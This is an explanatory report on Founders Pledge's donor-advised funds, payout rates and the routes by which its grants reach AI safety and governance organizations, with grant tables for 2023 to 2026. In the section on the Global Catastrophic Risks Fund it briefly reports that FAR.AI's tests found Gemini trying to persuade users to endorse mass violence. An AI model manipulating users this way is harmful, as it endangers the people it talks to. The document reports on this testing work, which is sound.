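Grants grew every year, but in 2024 income grew much faster. The group's restricted funds, which it can use only for particular purposes, rose from £27.7 million to £111.7 million. They include the money in members' accounts.

In 2024, 86% of the grant money went to 44 recipients, which each received at least £645,000. Some of the money still had to be passed on before it reached a working charity, including £5 million that went to an arm of Open Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker.

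Most of the buildup was in the United States, and the US charity, Founders Pledge Inc, held most of the money at the end of 2024. It took in $144.6 million that year and spent $34.6 million, including about $26.3 million in grants, according to Kindora. Over the previous three years it had received $87.1 million and spent $91.4 million, according to its returns on ProPublica. The UK charity made most of the group's grants in 2024. At that year's exchange rates, the US charity's grants came to only about £21 million of the £148.9 million total.

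In 2024 the group moved £5.3 million from restricted funds to its general funds, which pay for salaries and other running costs. The only explanation in the notes is that the transfer brought the restricted funds into line with the balances in members' accounts. The group may have been correcting an earlier mistake in how it categorised the money, but the sum is large compared with the £7.3 million it spent from general funds that year, and it deserves a better explanation.

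Audited figures for 2025 are harder to find. In June 2026, the latest accounts listed by the Charity Commission were for 2024. The next accounts were due by the end of October, so they may be on the register by now. The latest US return on ProPublica is also for 2024. Kindora dates some grants 2025, but its totals match the 2024 return, so those grants were almost certainly made in 2024.

Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* reports almost $298 million granted to charities in 2025, including $196 million to recommended opportunities. The largest grant ever to a recommended opportunity, $23 million, went to the climate group DEPLOY/US in December. These totals probably include giving that never passed through Founders Pledge's accounts, since the comparable figure for 2024, $238 million (£186 million), was a quarter higher than the grants in its audited accounts. The 2025 figure suggests that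 grants kept growing, but it doesn't show how much money was still waiting to be granted at the end of the year.

### Should the money be allowed to wait?

Critics of donor-advised funds object that donors get the tax relief immediately but, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can GoFundMe's New DAF Tool Supercharge Charitable Giving* puts it, "face no deadline" for passing the money on. A founder who contributes $1 million might save $350,000 in tax this year and make no grants until 2040. Meanwhile, the public has given up the tax revenue, and the sponsor and its investment managers collect fees. The delay can continue after the donor dies, since Founders Pledge lets members name a successor for the account.

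The usual reply is that donors need time to choose well. This argument applies especially well to founders, because an exit can bring in most of a lifetime's income in one tax year, when a deduction is also worth most. Without a DAF, a founder who sold in November would have a few weeks to pick charities. Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* makes a similar case for its investment options, which let money grow tax-free while members decide on their grants.

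Money already in a charitable fund can also move quickly in an emergency. When the climate group Breakthrough Energy suddenly closed down much of its work in March 2025, Founders Pledge's Climate Fund made a $3.5 million grant in response. But a donor who waits too long, say ten years, can miss the time when a grant would help. Founders Pledge credits members' quick donations with getting two new organizations started, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and Global Shield, and thinks that neither would likely exist without them.

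The need for time justifies a delay of a few years, but not an unlimited one. Founders Pledge already runs accounts with a deadline in Germany, where the two-year rule applies. A longer deadline is also possible. A 2021 US Senate bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have reserved the immediate deduction for DAF gifts that reached charities within 15 years.

British and American accounts have no such deadline. Founders Pledge said so in its 2024 US terms, and its 2026 US brochure omits the statement but sets no deadline. Founders Pledge Inc is probably also no longer subject to the one legal minimum it used to face, because private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year and public charities need not. That minimum made little difference at the time, since Founders Pledge Inc was paying out far more.

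### What one year's figures can show

A common measure of a DAF sponsor's payout divides its grants for the year by the assets it held at the start of the year, which inflates the rate for any sponsor that is growing fast. For Founders Pledge in 2024, this gives 537%, but the rate is 56% if the denominator also includes the new money that arrived during the year. For the US charity, the two rates are 394% and 17%.

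The accounts show that most of the group's restricted grants in 2024 came from money received that year. The group started the year with £27.7 million in restricted funds and made £148.9 million in grants from restricted funds. Even if it used the whole opening balance, roughly £120 million must have come from new money. The group therefore paid out, or at least firmly committed, about half of the year's new restricted money within 12 months.

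The overall rate at which money leaves members' accounts is a weaker guide to what an ordinary member does than it seems, because a few very large donors account for much of the flow. Donors in the Philanthropy Partnership programme made $89 million of grants in 2024. When their money moves quickly, the overall rate can look high even if some smaller accounts have made no grants.

Not all of the £111.7 million left at the end of 2024 was waiting for members to decide where to give it. The financial accounts combine members' DAFs with pooled funds, including the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge set up in 2021 to invest until the best time to give, which may be centuries away. Some of the rest may have arrived in the last week of December. Measuring how long money waits would require Founders Pledge to publish what share of each year's contributions had been granted after one,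 three and five years, and how many DAFs had made no grants in that time.

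## How money reaches AI safety and governance organizations

An AI safety or governance organization can receive Founders Pledge money in several ways, and a different person picks the recipient in each.

| Route | Who picks the recipient | In the group's accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| A member's DAF | The member, if the charity approves | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Founders Pledge's fund managers | Yes |
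| Patient Philanthropy Fund | A management committee | Yes |
| Advice to very wealthy partners | The donor, using Founders Pledge's research | Only if the money passes through the group |
| An outside donor using Founders Pledge as a go-between | The donor or the donor's advisers | Yes |
| A member's gift outside the group | The member | No |

A member with a DAF can recommend any AI charity, whether or not Founders Pledge's researchers have looked at it. Alongside a report on advanced AI, the researchers recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a UK think tank), the Institute for Law and AI, the Effective Institutions Project and FAR.AI (a nonprofit that researches and tests the safety of AI systems).

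### The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund

The main thematic fund for AI is the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers nuclear weapons, pandemics and conflict between great powers. Anyone can contribute, but the fund's managers choose the grants. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* page lists Matt Lerner, the group's head of research, as program lead, with Sammy Martin and Eli Sepulveda on the team. Christian Ruhl co-led the fund in 2025 and for part of 2026.

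The managers generally review grants every quarter and can move faster when something is urgent. Founders Pledge asks charities not to send its funds unsolicited applications and says it will publicize any open round, so a charity usually has to either wait for the researchers to find it or get an introduction.

In 2025 the fund granted $1.68 million to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* for the fund. Eight of them, worth about $1.39 million, dealt at least partly with AI, though none of the ten grants paid for technical research on making AI systems safe. The largest, at $400,000, was mainly about how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, but also covered the possible effects of advanced AI agents. Much of the rest went to unofficial diplomacy. The Center for a New American Security received $250,000 to bring together experts from the US, Japan, South Korea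 and Taiwan, because the three Asian economies make much of the equipment and many of the chips that advanced AI needs. INHR received $200,000 for talks on AI and biosecurity between American and Chinese experts. The Tarbell Center received $100,000 for AI journalism, enough for about 14 stories and a year's salary for one fellow.

The fund moved closer to technical work in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants.

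| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organizations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month project on manipulation tests, also for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions |
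| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

The fund itself paid about $965,000 of this. The other $200,000 came from the Founders Pledge community, half for FAR.AI and half for Apart.

The case for the FAR.AI grant is the easiest to check because it rests on work FAR.AI had already done. In earlier tests, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is riskier because it depends on polling and press coverage protecting the UK's AI Security Institute from a loss of political support. It will be hard to tell afterwards whether they did.

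The fund could have given more. It took in $8.25 million in 2025, far more than in all its earlier years combined, and had $7.46 million available in early December. Founders Pledge said it would spend the "vast majority" of this in the coming quarters. The five AI grants used about 13% of it, though the fund also supports other causes.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests contributions until the best time to give, could one day make a large grant to reduce risks from AI. Founders Pledge launched it in October 2021 with $1 million from early supporters and planned to develop it over ten years and eventually make it a separate charity, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*.

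For now, the fund is a special trust inside Founders Pledge Ltd and has no legal identity of its own. In English charity law, a special trust is money or property that a charity holds for a particular purpose, under terms that apply only to that property. Founders Pledge Ltd is the sole trustee, but according to Founders Pledge, it has handed all management to a committee it appointed of specialists in the timing of giving. The committee decides when to spend the money and on what, while Founders Pledge Ltd owns the money and stays legally responsible for it.

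The fund is a poor source of money for AI organizations that need it this year. It plans to grant less than 1% of its value each year until the right moment comes, so even a $10 million fund would give away under $100,000 a year. Grants could increase quickly if the committee decides that AI has created the emergency it was saving for. The committee could also wait too long, and contributors have no vote on the timing.

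### Advice to donors, and money passing through

The Philanthropy Partnership program, for ultra-wealthy donors, moves far more money than the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Staff and each donor work out research questions together, the researchers recommend charities, and the donor decides which ones to fund. Founders Pledge does not break the program's grants down by cause, so the share going to AI is unknown.

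Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page also lists "advised grants", which the fund's managers found and evaluated but outside philanthropists paid for. One was $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2024, for work on nuclear escalation. The page says the donors use their own giving arrangements, but the introduction to Hannah Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* says advised grants typically use Founders Pledge's infrastructure. At least some of the Carnegie money probably did, since the group's 2024 accounts include £2.1 million for Carnegie.

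Founders Pledge also passes on money from donors advised by other organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors on grants, many of them for AI safety. One of these donors is Jaan Tallinn, who is also a general adviser to Founders Pledge. In 2025 the fund recommended $527,000 from Tallinn for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, plus a separate $38,000, and named Founders Pledge Inc as the receiving charity. In 2026 it recommended $429,000 plus a separate $650,000 from Tallinn, and $3,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, with Founders Pledge Ltd as the receiving charity.

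In 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had two kinds of support connected with Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge's own managers chose a $100,000 grant, and another organization's process produced recommendations worth about $1.1 million.

An AI charity could also receive millions from members who fulfil their pledges without giving through Founders Pledge, and only those members or the charity could disclose the donations.

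### AI grants in the 2023 accounts

The group's accounts list the institutions that received its larger grants. For 2023, these include five organizations that clearly work on AI safety. The dollar figures in the table are partly reconstructed, for reasons explained below it.

| Recipient | Accounts | Probable amount in dollars | Worth in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | £2,301,470 | $1,846,000 | £1.48 million |
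| Cooperative AI Foundation | £2,245,869 | $1,801,400 | £1.44 million |
| FAR.AI | £1,430,003 | $1,147,000 | £0.92 million |
| Center for AI Safety | £1,133,281 | $909,000 | £0.73 million |
| Redwood Research | £745,547 | $598,000 | £0.48 million |

The accounts list £7.9 million in grants to the five, about 8% of that year's total, but the figures look wrong. GrantExec's *Founders Pledge Inc* page, which copies the US charity's tax return, lists $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety, worth about £729,000 in 2023, when a pound cost roughly $1.25. The accounts list £1,133,281, which is 909,000 multiplied by 1.2467. Somebody seems to have converted dollars to pounds by multiplying by the exchange rate instead of dividing.

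The two records for Redwood Research differ by the same factor, as do those for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on AI and other large-scale risks. GrantExec has no matching figure for the other three organizations in the table, but reversing the multiplication gives exactly $1,846,000 for the Alignment Research Center and $1,147,000 for FAR.AI. Grantmakers tend to choose round numbers, so the same mistake probably affects the figures for these two organizations, though this is less certain for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

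If all five figures contain the error, the organizations received about £5.1 million, or 5% to 6% of the year's grants. The group's total of £101.1 million for 2023 may also be too high, by as much as £15 million if every grant from the US charity went through the same conversion.

The total for the five also leaves out organizations that work only partly on AI safety. The 2023 list includes £1.1 million each for two of these, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could lead to conflict and suffering.

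### AI grants in 2024

The 2024 accounts list £859,593 for the Center for AI Safety, the only organization they name that is devoted to AI safety. They also list £3,191,700 for the RAND Corporation and £1,456,780 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Both work on AI policy, but RAND also studies defense, health and education, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on biosecurity. Because the accounts don't give the purpose of any grant, the amounts for these two organizations can't safely be counted as AI funding.

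The apparent fall from 2023 is mostly due to the accounts' reporting cutoff. The accounts combine all grants under £645,000 (about $822,000) into one line, worth £21.2 million in 2024. The US return has a much lower threshold. Kindora, which copies the return, lists seven more AI organizations whose grants fell below the accounts' cutoff.

The last column below gives what each organization was due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, after subtracting advances.

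| Recipient | US return, 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,096,000 | $1,096,000 |
| Palisade Research | $726,000 | $356,000 |
| MATS Research | $584,000 | $584,000 |
| Safe AI Forum | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | $528,000 |
| FAR.AI | $367,304 | $363,000 |
| METR | $184,000 | $184,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | $147,000 | $147,000 |

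The US charity granted these eight organizations $4.18 million, about 16% of the total it granted that year. Five of the amounts exactly match those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant round.

### Did Founders Pledge choose them?

Most of the AI grants, by dollar value, in Founders Pledge's 2024 US return should probably not be read as a sign that Founders Pledge thinks the recipients are good charities.

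Five exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and there are more among organizations that receive money for several projects. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $371,000, the sum of three recommendations in the round, and Rethink Priorities received $520,000, the sum of four. Most likely, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders chose these grants and a donor paid for them through an account at Founders Pledge.

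The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the source of money for all five exact matches. This is strong evidence about who chose these grants, but the identity of the account holder is still an inference, because neither Tallinn nor Founders Pledge appears to have said publicly that the payments in the return came from an account of his. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he funded $51 million of grants that year, nearly twice what the whole US charity granted, so much of that money must have gone through other channels.

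Founders Pledge's researchers may have approved of some of these charities anyway. They have recommended FAR.AI, which appears in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, Founders Pledge's database of organizations it has vetted and funded. This is good evidence that the researchers rate FAR.AI highly, but not that they chose this particular payment. A charity missing from the database may still have been vetted and funded, because Founders Pledge leaves some out for confidentiality.

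### How to trace a grant

The UK accounts are a good place to start tracing a large grant, followed by the US return for the same year. For the Center for AI Safety in 2024, the accounts show £859,593 and the return shows $1,096,000. That implies a rate of $1.275 to the pound, which was normal that year, so these are almost certainly the same money, paid by the US charity. The return shows only $1 million (about £784,000) of RAND's £3.2 million, so some other part of the group must have paid most of it.

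The return itself, which ProPublica links to, is the safest source because databases that copy it can get the years wrong. GrantExec and Kindora both date the grants a year late.

The next places to look are the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund's page and outside grantmakers' announcements. The fund's managers chose the grants on its page, except those under "advised grants". Small differences between sources are normal. The fund's page lists the Future Matters grant as $295,960 in July 2026, while the article about the first half of the year gives $301,600. An outside grantmaker's list can show that Founders Pledge was only passing money on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,083,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2024, again with Founders Pledge as the receiving charity. If Founders Pledge passed that money on in the same year, it would make up more than half of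 the £1.46 million in the accounts.

The recipient's accounts or list of funders sometimes name the donor. If they don't, the donor usually can't be identified from public records. The UK accounts give neither the donor nor the route, and the US return describes the purpose of each of these grants only as "fund charitable activities". For grants abroad, US returns generally give the region but not the recipient's name. The British and German charities don't publish a full list of smaller grants, so a £300,000 grant from a UK account to a British AI lab could leave no public trace unless someone involved announced it.

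In 2024, the US charity paid $741,500 to Ashgro, which receives and manages money for projects that have no charitable status of their own. Ashgro hosts many AI safety projects, but the return doesn't show which of them got the money. A researcher counting AI grants has to ask Ashgro, find the projects' own announcements, or leave the sum out.
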